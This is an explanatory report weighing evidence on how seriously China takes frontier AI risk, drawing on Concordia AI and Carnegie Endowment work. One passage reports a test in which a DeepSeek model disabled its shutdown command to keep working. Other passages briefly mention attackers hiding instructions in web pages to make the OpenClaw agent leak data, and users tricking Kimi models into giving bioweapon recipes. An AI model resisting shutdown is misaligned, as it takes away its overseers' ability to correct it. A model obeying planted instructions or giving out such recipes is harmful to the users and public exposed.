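# How Seriously Does China Take Frontier AI Risk? The Assessments of Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and the Critics of Hawkish Views

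## Who assesses China's attitude to AI risk, and what would "serious" mean?

Analysts of Chinese technology policy disagree about whether China takes the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) seriously. In an interview that CBS aired on 8 November 2026 and published as CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), President Donald Trump said of the AI race that "We're leading number one" and that "China has no guardrails", as quoted in the Financial Express report *'China has no guardrails'*. Brian Tse, chief executive of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, had argued the opposite in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, a 2025 op-ed in *Time* magazine. The dispute matters beyond specialists because, as Tse complains, Americans who believe that China ignores safety use that belief to justify ignoring it too.

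Trump's remark was not absolute, because he made an exception for whatever President Xi Jinping decides. Twelve days after the broadcast, back from a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, he announced that the two of them would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to the NPR story on KJZZ's site, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not explain on either occasion what he would count as a guardrail, so the terms need defining first.

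### Frontier risk, loss of control and *anquan*

Frontier AI risk here means the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The two main risks are that people could misuse these systems to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, and that people could lose control of them, meaning the systems act outside human direction in ways that people cannot reliably stop or correct.

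The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain, covers similar risks. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. It also has a category for systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, which fall outside the narrower meaning used here.

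A test by Fangcun AI, a company with roots in Tsinghua University in Beijing, produced a small example of the behaviour that makes researchers worry about control. Its evaluators warned a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that it faced shutdown, without telling it clearly how to respond. In some instances the model turned off the shutdown command and kept working, as the news agency AFP reported in the Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal* (2026). This was a staged test, and the result falls far short of a system escaping its operators in the real world. Scientists everywhere disagree about how likely such an escape is and how soon it could happen, so a Chinese official who thinks it remote isn't necessarily careless.

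The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". "AI *anquan*" can therefore refer to a system that escapes human control, a model that hackers can break into, or a chatbot that discusses a forbidden political subject, so any count of Chinese documents on "AI safety" depends on how the word is interpreted. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, shows how much the meaning depends on context. China's first rules on algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations aimed at stopping politically sensitive or otherwise unlawful content. When the Communist Party leadership called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, the phrase appeared in a passage on disaster relief, drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section covered AI-generated content. Sheehan concluded that the leadership had large-scale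 threats to public safety in mind, though he could not tell which ones. Some translators use both English words. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes "safety/security", as in his translation *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

### The Chinese bodies

Four institutions come up throughout the dispute. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, and has led work on the country's binding AI rules. TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, writes many of China's technical AI standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry that also tests AI products. This year it invited companies to register for a new round of assessments, which Ding's newsletter covered in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.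 Shanghai AI Lab is a state-affiliated research laboratory and, according to Sheehan, one of the country's most prolific sources of technical AI safety work. In February 2025, China also launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), its counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes.

The four have people in common. TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in 2026, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists its leaders. The chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, who used the first meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The vice-chairs come from CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the national computer emergency response team and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology. Zhou has argued for an urgent shift of AI research towards safety, and he now drafts standards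 with specialists from the police and cybersecurity, so the group covers both senses of *anquan*, safety and security.

### The analysts

Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise for AI safety and governance. Its founder, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI, according to his profile for a Singapore conference, SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). Since 2023 Concordia has published a series of reports titled *State of AI Safety in China*. The spring 2024 edition draws on technical papers, domestic rules, diplomacy, company practice, expert views and public opinion. The latest edition came out in July 2026. Between editions Concordia sends out a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

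Concordia AI is based in Beijing and writes in English for foreign readers, so its reports are only loosely "Western" assessments of China, though people often have them in mind when they use that term. It also takes part in the field it describes, since it tests models on its own risk-monitoring platform and held a safety forum at the World AI Conference, a large annual gathering in Shanghai. This work gives it knowledge that outsiders lack, but also a reason to want foreigners to think well of the field. That incentive is relevant to reading its findings but doesn't show that they are distorted.

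The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a think tank in Washington. Sheehan and Scott Singer direct its China AI Initiative, which uses Chinese-language sources, data, and interviews and other fieldwork. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy, so "Carnegie's view" here means what these researchers and their co-authors have written. Their work includes a study of CnAISDA (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that describes the new body as a victory for a group of Chinese advocates who had long warned of catastrophic risk.

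Concordia's and Carnegie's assessments are not fully independent. Carnegie's Singer and Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng both belong to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*, which Singer and Jane Munga (2026) described on Carnegie's site as the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. Researchers who share projects and contacts may also share assumptions about which Chinese scientists and papers matter. Agreement between the two organisations is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected ones.

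The hawkish view, by contrast, is that China is a reckless or insincere rival on AI, so the United States must above all stay ahead. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, is closer to this view. Its paper *Red Lines* (2026) begins with the ways China's advanced AI threatens American national security and then assesses the state of Chinese systems.

Some sceptics are not hawks, though. Singer had found a surprising consensus on safeguards between leading developers in the two countries. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, replied in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). It welcomed dialogue on catastrophic risk but warned that the search for common ground can hide how the Party sees AI and its strategic importance. Ding belongs in neither camp, and his translations let English readers check the claims of both.

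Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo, both contributors to the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, are among the writers who reject the picture of a reckless China. They attended the 2026 conference in Shanghai and described it with colleagues in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The research firm Trivium China (2026) concluded from Xi's speech at the same conference that Beijing will "double down on AI safety", perhaps with tighter control over the release of new open-source models.

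### Three questions inside one

"Does China take it seriously?" runs together three questions, and analysts who seem to contradict each other are sometimes answering different ones.

The answer depends partly on who "China" is. It may mean the Party leadership, the regulators, the scientists or the companies, and a claim that is true of a leading scientist may be false of a company chief executive and unproven for the Politburo. These groups became concerned at different times and to different degrees. In Sheehan's history the scientists came first. In 2021 Gao Wen, director of a major laboratory and an adviser to the government, co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. The paper warned that the default result would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, perhaps the country's most respected computer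 scientist, signed joint warnings with foreign colleagues from 2023. Policy documents followed, in vaguer words. As of 2024, the leading companies had published relatively little safety research. The scientists also differ. At the 2024 Shanghai conference, Gao said that AI with general human abilities was a distant possibility, while Yao pressed for urgency.

It also matters which risk the concern is about. Tse's op-ed reports that regulators require safety assessments before companies release generative AI, and that they recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. Those figures show that the state enforces its rules, but not that it enforces them against catastrophic risk. Tse's colleague Ng, in the talk *AI Policy in China*, said in 2024 that regulators had until then concentrated on social stability and data security. Views also vary from one frontier risk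 to another. A major state-affiliated think tank, whose report Concordia summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*, accepted that highly capable AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. These priorities can change. According to a headline in Concordia's newsletter of 10 September 2026, China's AI regulator has flagged loss of control and biological risks.

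Trump and Tse both compare China with the United States, but the public record of incidents makes that comparison difficult. Most of the alarming incidents in public view have come from American laboratories, as AFP noted in the Khaleej Times. China's shorter record could mean that its developers take more care. It could equally mean that their models are weaker, as some insiders told AFP, or that the laboratories do not disclose incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told AFP that Chinese laboratories are afraid of disclosures that would hurt their reputation abroad.

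The other possible standard is what the danger calls for. A country can do better than its rival and still fall far short of that. Yao and his foreign co-authors proposed one such standard in 2023, when they asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. No government has set a standard that the others accept. Bengio and colleagues find that most efforts to manage these risks worldwide remain voluntary.

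### Five grades of evidence

Evidence of concern also differs in strength, mainly because some signs require more sacrifice than others. The following chapters sort the signs into five grades, from weak to strong: statements, research, non-binding standards, binding rules and restraint that requires sacrifice. The ordering is this reference's own. Ng similarly sorts Chinese policy from voluntary standards up to binding regulation, but her scale leaves out what people say and what companies give up.

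Statements are the easiest sign of seriousness to give. On 19 November 2026 Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the Party-run newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). An expert committee of China's science ministry had used much the same phrase in 2021, and Xi had used it in 2023.

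Research takes money and years of skilled work. Tse cites the number of Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety, which more than doubled in a year. This growth is good evidence of how seriously scientists take the risk, but weaker evidence about the officials who fund them.

Non-binding standards record which dangers an official body recognises. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a catalogue of risks and countermeasures now in its third version, includes the possibility that AI may become uncontrollable. Companies face no penalty for ignoring it, and risks named in official advice can be left out of later requirements. In February 2024, TC260 advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons. The first draft of the resulting national standard, three months later, did not specify those long-term risks.

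The state can enforce binding rules. Before companies offer generative AI to the Chinese public, they must register it and assess its *anquan* themselves. Ng points out that regulators could add a test for help with biological weapons to this procedure if they became worried enough. But a strong rule can have nothing to do with frontier risk. The rules on AI companions described in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* are binding, and their strictest provision protects children from virtual partners.

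Costly restraint means giving up capability, revenue, speed or influence to lower a risk. AFP reports that some Chinese companies are deliberately scaling back their models' hacking abilities, and in October 2026 Concordia's newsletter named Kimi, the model family of the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as an example. Developers that do this may lose customers who want the same skills for legitimate security work. The restraint is partial at best, since American security companies have reported that users can trick Kimi models into giving recipes for biological weapons.

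The ordering has exceptions. The Party's decision of July 2024 was only a statement, but Ng counts documents of that rank among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks, and ministries write rules in response to them. The grades also measure what an actor has given up, not why. Sheehan observed that China had reasons to sign the Bletchley summit declaration whether or not its leaders shared the fears in it, because they did not want others to write the international rules without them. Motive is just as uncertain at the top of the scale, where a company may weaken its model's hacking skills because it fears a disaster or because it wants to protect its reputation with foreign customers.

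## What do Concordia AI's reports measure, and what do they find?

Concordia AI has published four editions of *State of AI Safety in China*, in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The first two cover the same six subjects, from domestic policy to public opinion. Concordia measures research by counting papers. For most of the other subjects, its analysts read laws, speeches, company reports and polls and judge how much each one deals with frontier risk, so those findings depend more on judgement than the paper counts do.

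### The 2023 and 2024 editions

The first edition ran to about 160 pages, and Concordia knew of no earlier attempt to map the whole field. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, reproduces the executive summary. On policy, Concordia found that China had built powerful tools, including a register of algorithms and compulsory safety and security reviews. Regulators were not yet using them against frontier risks, but Concordia thought they could do so later. On international governance, Xi had just announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, and Chinese officials clearly preferred to hold AI talks under the United Nations.

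Scientists were further along. At least 13 notable laboratories had released preprints (papers posted before peer review) on AI safety in the previous year. Most used variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Some researchers had also written safety tests for Chinese models, though not for dangerous capabilities. In 2016 only a few leading experts had publicly raised concerns about advanced AI, but by 2023 such concerns were often debated at China's main AI conferences.

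Concordia called the companies' approach to frontier risk largely passive. The tests the companies disclosed dealt mainly with truthfulness and toxic content. Concordia had little good evidence on public opinion because the surveys were old, small and vaguely worded. Respondents in one survey thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with general human abilities) posed a risk to human existence, but still wanted scientists to build it.

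Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) updated the assessment seven months later in *The State of AI Safety in China*. China had signed the Bletchley declaration, issued a joint statement on AI with France and agreed to official talks with the United States. Yet it had made no new binding rules on frontier AI in the previous six months. National leaders were promoting both faster AI development and stronger *anquan*, "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues". The Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of priorities, did not mention AGI or large models.

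A standard that TC260 issued in February 2024 shows the difference in priorities. For ordinary content problems, it required companies to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, 96 per cent of which had to comply. It also mentioned long-term risks, such as deception and self-replication, but set no concrete measures for them.

Experts gave the strongest warnings. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western participants agreed on five red lines for AI: it should not replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, help people develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. The Chinese signatories included a former vice-minister of foreign affairs and the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu. Gao Wen, who had briefed Xi on AI in 2018, wrote about possible human extinction in newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department.

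Company practice had changed less. Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu and the developer DeepSeek had each described how they trained models to follow human intentions, but none reported testing for frontier risks. Ant Group, a financial technology company, claimed that nearly 20 per cent of its technical staff on large models worked on ethics, but Concordia could not verify this. The only new poll found that 63 per cent of respondents thought continued AI development might lead to loss of control. Over two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, and it isn't clear what the pollsters meant by "loss of control".

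### The 2025 and 2026 editions

By 2025 Concordia's conclusions about the state had become much more positive. In his August 2025 op-ed, Tse cites that year's edition for the claims that AI safety had become a political priority and that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined.

Concordia's newsletter from the same year makes the second claim less impressive. China had just released its first national standards on AI security, but according to *AI Safety in China #21* they still addressed current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. The government seemed in no hurry to pass a general AI law. Diplomacy had moved further, with a first official dialogue between China and Britain. At the 2025 conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank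 warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The organisers released a global action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia could not tell how it would be carried out.

The July 2026 edition focuses mainly on the rise of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports Concordia's finding that Chinese concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do. That would be a significant change, since China's earlier rules dealt mostly with political content.

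Events in the spring support this. After the AI agent OpenClaw spread in China, the national computer emergency response team warned that attackers could hide instructions in web pages and make the agent leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users, and the phrase got more than a million views on one social network, Concordia AI reported.

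A Chinese standards report on agents, however, dealt mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. Concordia AI found only some concern about loss of human control, in the report's proposals to limit an agent's autonomy and let people intervene. Officials have moved closer to addressing frontier risks, but mostly through ordinary computer security.

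Concordia's 2026 findings on companies are its least flattering. Thorbecke writes that only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any model release over the past year. This is a low bar, because a developer meets it by publishing results with a single model, whatever the tests covered.

### How Concordia counts papers

The figure people quote most often from these reports is the growth in research. For the 2024 edition, Concordia collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It kept only those that studied frontier models, which in practice meant large models and AI models for scientific research. This rule clearly defined the set of papers but left out many safety papers on smaller models.

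Concordia then sorted the papers by research direction. Alignment covers work on making AI systems' behaviour beneficial to society, and robustness covers resistance to attacks and other disturbances. Monitoring includes tests for dangerous abilities and attempts to explain what happens inside a model. The last category, systemic safety, covers broader problems such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and fake images.

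The monthly average was 6 papers over the first seven months and nearly 15 over the next six. That is roughly 130 papers in all, two-thirds of them from the second period.

To find the research groups behind the papers, Concordia noted the last two or three authors listed on each one, since the senior people who guide a project usually sign last. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers was among those last authors on three or more papers. Eleven groups did, down from 13 in the 2023 edition, because Concordia raised the threshold. It dropped five groups, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four. Eight of the 11 had a senior safety author who had been nominated for a major conference prize or ranked among the most cited 2 per cent of scientists in their field. Zhou and colleagues admit that these honours are incomplete and lagging measures. The honours reflect a researcher's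 whole career, most of which may have had nothing to do with safety.

The later figures are growth rates. Tse wrote in August 2025 that the number of frontier safety papers had more than doubled in a year, and Thorbecke reports that monthly output rose by roughly 60 per cent from June 2025 to April 2026. Every edition shows an increase. The rates can't safely be multiplied to get a current monthly total, because each has its own baseline and conference deadlines can affect a comparison between two single months.

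The "frontier safety" category in this count is also broader than frontier risk as this report uses the term. The 2024 edition includes work on watermarking AI-generated text and detecting deepfakes, and a test of whether models respect Chinese values such as harmony. Other papers are much closer to catastrophic risks. Shanghai AI Lab published test questions on biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and managing critical infrastructure, and a team at Tianjin University tested models for signs of power-seeking. A rise in the total could come from either kind of paper.

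### What more papers would prove

Thorbecke concludes from the 60 per cent rise and the shift towards agents that China already takes the risks seriously, and that the remaining task is to reassure its officials that safety talks are not a way of containing the country. But a count of papers is not enough to show how seriously officials take the risks.

The 2024 edition doesn't give the total number of Chinese AI papers for the same months, so it can't show whether safety took a growing share of researchers' effort. Research on large language models boomed worldwide after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. If the number of Chinese papers on large models also grew two and a half times, safety's share of them stayed the same. Concordia also counts only work on frontier models, which makes this harder to judge, because some of the growth may come from researchers who already worked on safety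 and moved from small models to large ones.

The bigger problem is that scientists choose most of their own subjects, so their papers may not reflect the state's concerns. The 2024 edition covers the state and the laboratories over the same six months. In that time the monthly number of papers more than doubled, but Zhou and colleagues found no new binding rules on frontier AI and no sign that national leaders were giving it higher priority. Two of the 11 groups are also weak evidence of Chinese concern because of their ties to the United States. One belonged to Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in the region, and the researchers who did the relevant work at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were in the United States.

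A count of state grants over several years would be better evidence of the government's interest in AI safety than a count of papers. In 2024 the National Natural Science Foundation of China invited its first applications for projects on value alignment, meaning work to make AI systems act on human values. One call offered 3 million yuan, about $400,000, and two of its six research directions concerned safety. That shows official interest, but the amount would support only a few university teams.

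Scientists' interest can still lead to state policy. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace CnAISDA to researchers and policy experts who pressed for an AI safety institute. A larger research community gives a government more people to consult and recruit when it decides to act. The growth in papers is therefore evidence that China could respond competently to frontier risk, though not that its leadership has decided to.

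A matching count of American AI safety papers would show whether China's growth is unusual or follows a worldwide trend. The comparison would have to treat papers with authors in both countries consistently, and find a way to include work that American companies publish on their own websites or keep private. The American count would probably be larger, because much of the field grew up around laboratories in the United States and Britain. But the comparison would not show how concerned either government is. American researchers have kept publishing on AI safety under presidents with opposite views on regulating AI, so the number of papers is a poor guide to the US government's views, and there is no obvious reason it should be a better guide to the Chinese government's.

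### Tse's case for taking China at its word

In an op-ed in *Time*, Tse used these findings to criticise Americans who excuse their own neglect of safety by claiming that China neglects it too, and who conclude that racing ahead is safer. He thinks they are wrong about China and that racing ahead is a dangerous policy.

Tse's evidence about China comes mainly from the state. In April 2025 Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI, where he called the technology's risks "unprecedented". The government has also added AI safety to its plan for national emergencies, which covers dangers such as pandemics and cyberattacks. Tse also cites safety assessments before release, the removal of non-compliant products, new standards and the growth in safety papers. To explain this pattern, he quotes Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior officials, who said at Davos in January 2025 that without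 a brake under control, "you can't step on the accelerator with confidence". Tse concludes that Chinese leaders see safety as necessary for rapid AI development. He ends with what he sees as a missed opportunity, since Chinese and American officials last met to discuss AI risk in May 2024 and the second round that both sides had hinted at never took place.

The Politburo session and the emergency plan are the strongest evidence, because they come from the top of the political system and concern dangers to the public. They show that the leadership counts AI among the hazards it faces, though neither commits anyone to a particular safeguard. The standards and product removals show that regulators are active, but mostly on current harms. Ding's brake comparison can also be read less reassuringly, as an argument that safety measures allow faster development. China's science minister gave priority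 to development more plainly in an essay that Zhou and colleagues summarised the year before. He called for equal emphasis on development and governance, but under the principle that "development is the greatest security".

Even a reader who finds the evidence about China weak could accept part of Tse's conclusion. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, the harm would not depend on whether a rival had been careless first, so China's conduct can't fully justify American neglect of safety. Someone who thinks that falling behind China is the greater danger would reply that American precautions have a downside if China takes none. To that person, Chinese practice matters a great deal, including the finding that five of ten developers had reported no safety results with any release. According to Concordia AI, the two governments launched a new AI dialogue in May 2026, so the diplomatic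 complaint, at least, is now out of date.

### Reporting on a field it helps to build

Concordia also works in the field it measures. Besides testing models and holding forums, it advises on Chinese policy, trains new safety researchers and promotes international cooperation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) explains that an issue of the newsletter was delayed that year because staff were taking part in the Paris AI summit. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Concordia wrote a risk-management framework with Shanghai AI Lab. That lab was one of the 11 key groups in the 2024 edition.

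Some of these ties relate to particular findings. Zhou and colleagues named the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed industry body, as the alliance's most active group on frontier safety. Concordia was deputy chief expert on what appears to be the same committee. It had also received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Concordia disclosed the post and the fees in the 2024 edition, and said that no government or political group funded it and that none of the paid work was connected to the report.

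The worry is more about which facts Concordia selects than about whether it invents them. Concordia has an interest in the field's reputation abroad, and growth in Chinese safety research is partly a measure of its own success. An organisation in that position might notice every mention of loss of control and spend less time on documents that omit it. Publicity can also make China's concern look greater than a report does. In May 2024 the Carnegie Council, which is separate from the Carnegie Endowment, introduced its interview with Ng and Tse, *The State of AI Safety in China*, by stating that the Chinese government was "well-aware of the risks AI poses". The edition of the report that Concordia published five days later was much more guarded about the government.

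The best reply to doubts about Concordia AI's impartiality is that it publishes many unfavourable findings. When China released a white paper on arms control, Concordia pointed out that the government had warned about AI and dual-use chemicals but had not addressed biological, nuclear or cyber misuse. When Asia-Pacific leaders discussed AI in 2025, *AI Safety in China #23* noted that the talks seemed to focus more on development than safety. Two 2026 headlines about Concordia's own tests of AI models report that safety against loss of control "stagnates" and that risk indices "rise severalfold". In 2024, Concordia observed that DeepSeek claimed alignment with human values as its ultimate goal but reported no safety benchmark.

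These findings make Concordia more credible, though some of them also serve its interests. An organisation that offers safety expertise benefits when people learn that models are becoming more dangerous or that companies test too little. Concordia's findings about the state are better evidence of candour. For example, a Beijing organisation that wanted to flatter the government would have left out the 2024 judgement that national leaders had no apparent focus on frontier safety.

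Concordia publishes its database of papers, so a sceptic can remove the watermarking papers and count again, but outsiders cannot check which speeches and documents its analysts passed over. Zhou and colleagues left out autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks, and they also left out model theft and the physical security of AI facilities. The 2024 edition therefore offers little evidence on whether China would take its greatest risks in the armed forces.

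## How has the Carnegie Endowment's assessment changed since 2023?

Concordia AI mainly records what Chinese researchers, officials and companies do about frontier risk. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment focus on how ideas in China move from the scholars or journalists who first raise them to the ministries that write them into rules. Between 2023 and 2026, Sheehan and Singer became more confident that influential people in China worry about catastrophic risks. Their view of the leadership's priorities changed much less.

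### Information control in 2023

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan examined the rules that China had written or drafted on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. He traced the parts of each rule back to the people who had proposed them. Foreign commentators rarely studied the rules this closely, and many dismissed them as meaningless because the Party can ignore its own laws.

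Sheehan found that the overriding goal of China's AI regulations was to make AI serve the Party's agenda, above all by controlling information. Chinese state media first used the term "algorithmic recommendation" in 2017, during a Party backlash against ByteDance, whose news apps let algorithms decide what people read. Officials also wanted to limit AI's harm to society and make China the world leader in AI. Sheehan thought that leading the world in regulating AI was only a bonus. If Beijing had mainly wanted to impress foreigners, it would hardly have started with recommendation algorithms, which were not a major subject of international debate.

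Sheehan described policymaking as a funnel with four layers. A change in the real world, such as the release of ChatGPT, creates a problem, and the ideology of Xi and the Party shapes how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies argue about solutions in what he called the "world of ideas", and competing ministries then turn some of the proposals into rules. Proposals can move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets the direction, but Sheehan saw no sign that Xi was managing AI rules in detail.

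He could show that outsiders had influenced binding rules through this funnel. Academics and journalists documented how algorithms put food delivery workers in danger, and regulators added protections for workers to the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. The technology company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a milder term than "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it.

The 2023 paper barely mentions catastrophic risk. The closest reference is a table entry for the 2021 ethical norms from a science ministry committee, which called for human control over AI. Sheehan gave that call little attention at the time, but a year later it was central to his argument.

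Sheehan expected that a draft of a national AI law could appear in late 2023 or 2024. Instead, China delayed the law and kept adjusting its existing rules, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) history of Chinese AI policy. Sheehan's method is good for explaining where a rule came from, but this wrong forecast is a reason for caution when he uses early signals to predict a new one.

### How scientists' concerns reach the Party

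By August 2024 Sheehan saw "mounting evidence" that China shared Western scientists' concerns about extreme risks. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024), he wrote that for most of the previous five years it had been unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared them. His new evidence was research papers, public statements and government documents, drawn from the "world of ideas" and the Party leadership. None of these was a binding rule against catastrophic risk, so the article did not contradict his earlier finding about what drove regulation.

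Sheehan's explanation begins with the standing of senior scientists. Academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when developing policy, whereas company executives often dominate debates on AI policy in the United States. Gao Wen, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on self-improving AI, sits on several of these bodies. When Sheehan wrote, Gao was also the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, before he returned to China in 2004 and created a university programme whose graduates have founded leading AI companies. Singer and colleagues note that Xi has sent Yao a public letter of praise.

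The third figure, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, has the clearest link to policy. He chaired the committee that issued the 2021 norms, which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In October 2023 he and Yao co-wrote a paper warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. The same month, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which included almost the same phrase about human control. Sheehan took this as a sign that the Party leadership had endorsed a principle that until then had appeared only in one ministry's non-binding guidance.

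The public record shows who wrote the papers, who sat on the committees and how similar the wording is, but it is an inference that the scientists' warnings caused the leaders to change their language. The dates give some reason to doubt it. Gao briefed the Politburo in 2018, three years before his paper on runaway AI, so the briefing is not evidence that he warned its members about that danger. Xue's committee wrote its norms two years before he signed the warning about extinction.

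The influence may even have run the other way. Xi had called in 2018 for AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks leaders who used this phrase mostly meant national security and China's control over its own technology. A committee that advised a ministry had good political reasons to repeat the leader's language, whatever its members thought about rogue AI. Still, keeping AI "always under human control" is more specific than keeping it "controllable", and much closer to what worried the scientists. Sheehan's explanation is plausible, but the texts alone can't confirm it.

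Singer and colleagues had more evidence when they traced CnAISDA to the efforts of Yao, Xue and others, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They were more careful about what the leaders believed, writing that a recent speech by Xi suggested that the group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking. They also judged that the government probably backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in international discussions. The scientists may therefore have got their institute without persuading the leadership that the danger was urgent.

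More direct evidence of the scientists' influence would be an official's account of how a document came to be written, or a Party text that adopted a specific proposal only the scientists had made, such as a test for a particular dangerous ability. Sheehan's work on delivery workers offers evidence closer to this, because the added protections match a problem that academics and journalists had publicised. No comparable binding rule on loss of control had appeared by 2024.

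### The Third Plenum clause

Sheehan's most important evidence in 2024 was a clause calling for oversight of AI *anquan* in the decision of that July's Third Plenum. The plenum is a meeting of Party leaders that takes place about once every five years and produces a plan for economic and social policy. Its decision was far more authoritative than an expert committee's norms, but it dealt with AI safety in a few words.

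In the Party's official English version of the clause, the leadership promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translated it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The official version makes safety the purpose of the oversight, while Sheehan's is vaguer about the purpose but stronger about the means, since it includes regulation. Neither translation makes clear what *anquan* covers here, although the Party's translators chose "safety" over "security".

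Because the clause on AI was so brief, Sheehan looked at where the drafters had put it. It is in a long section on national security, under a subsection on public security that covers emergency response and disaster relief. It comes after food and drug safety and monitoring and early warning for biological threats, and directly after a call to strengthen cybersecurity. The drafters dealt with content made by generative AI in a separate section.

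This made Sheehan confident that the clause did not refer to the Party's worries about AI-generated content. It also suggested to him that the leaders had in mind large threats to public safety, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

The placement supports the first conclusion more strongly than the second. The drafters could have put a clause about censorship in another section. But the other items in the subsection range from unsafe food to biological threats, so the list gives little indication of the kind of AI danger they had in mind. The sentence just before the clause is about cybersecurity, and a reader could reasonably suppose that the leaders were thinking of hackers who attack or use AI systems.

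The Party's own explanations conflicted. An official explainer published with the decision mentioned AI's risks to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention the dangers that Western safety researchers discuss. An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, then came much closer to the scientists' concerns by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" and into keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable.

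The article carried less authority than its place of publication suggests. Singer and colleagues later reported that a senior government official in Jiangsu, an east coast province, wrote it. An official at that level does not speak for the Politburo, though the newspaper's editors evidently thought his interpretation acceptable. The official explainer probably deserves more weight, and it counts against reading the clause narrowly as a response to frontier risk.

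Sheehan called the result "a mixed picture". He thought the Party planned to act on large-scale risks from AI, but he did not claim to know which ones or what kind of regulation would follow. He also did not treat the clause as proof that China would create a safety institute.

Later evidence has supported his reading of its scale. Singer and colleagues report that the official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session called for systems of "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". The plenum used similar terms for biological threats. The leadership apparently sees AI as a possible source of emergencies, but the summary did not specify whether an emergency would mean an AI system that escapes human control or something more familiar, such as a cyberattack.

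### Development still comes first

Singer and Sheehan's work in 2025 put more emphasis on the limits of this concern. The Carnegie Endowment history describes Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a cycle in which leaders tighten control over technology companies when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen the rules to encourage growth when China seems to be falling behind. In April 2023, for example, the CAC proposed that companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, which was practically impossible. The final rules that July were much milder, because scholars and companies had objected, the economy was weak and ChatGPT had shown that China was behind.

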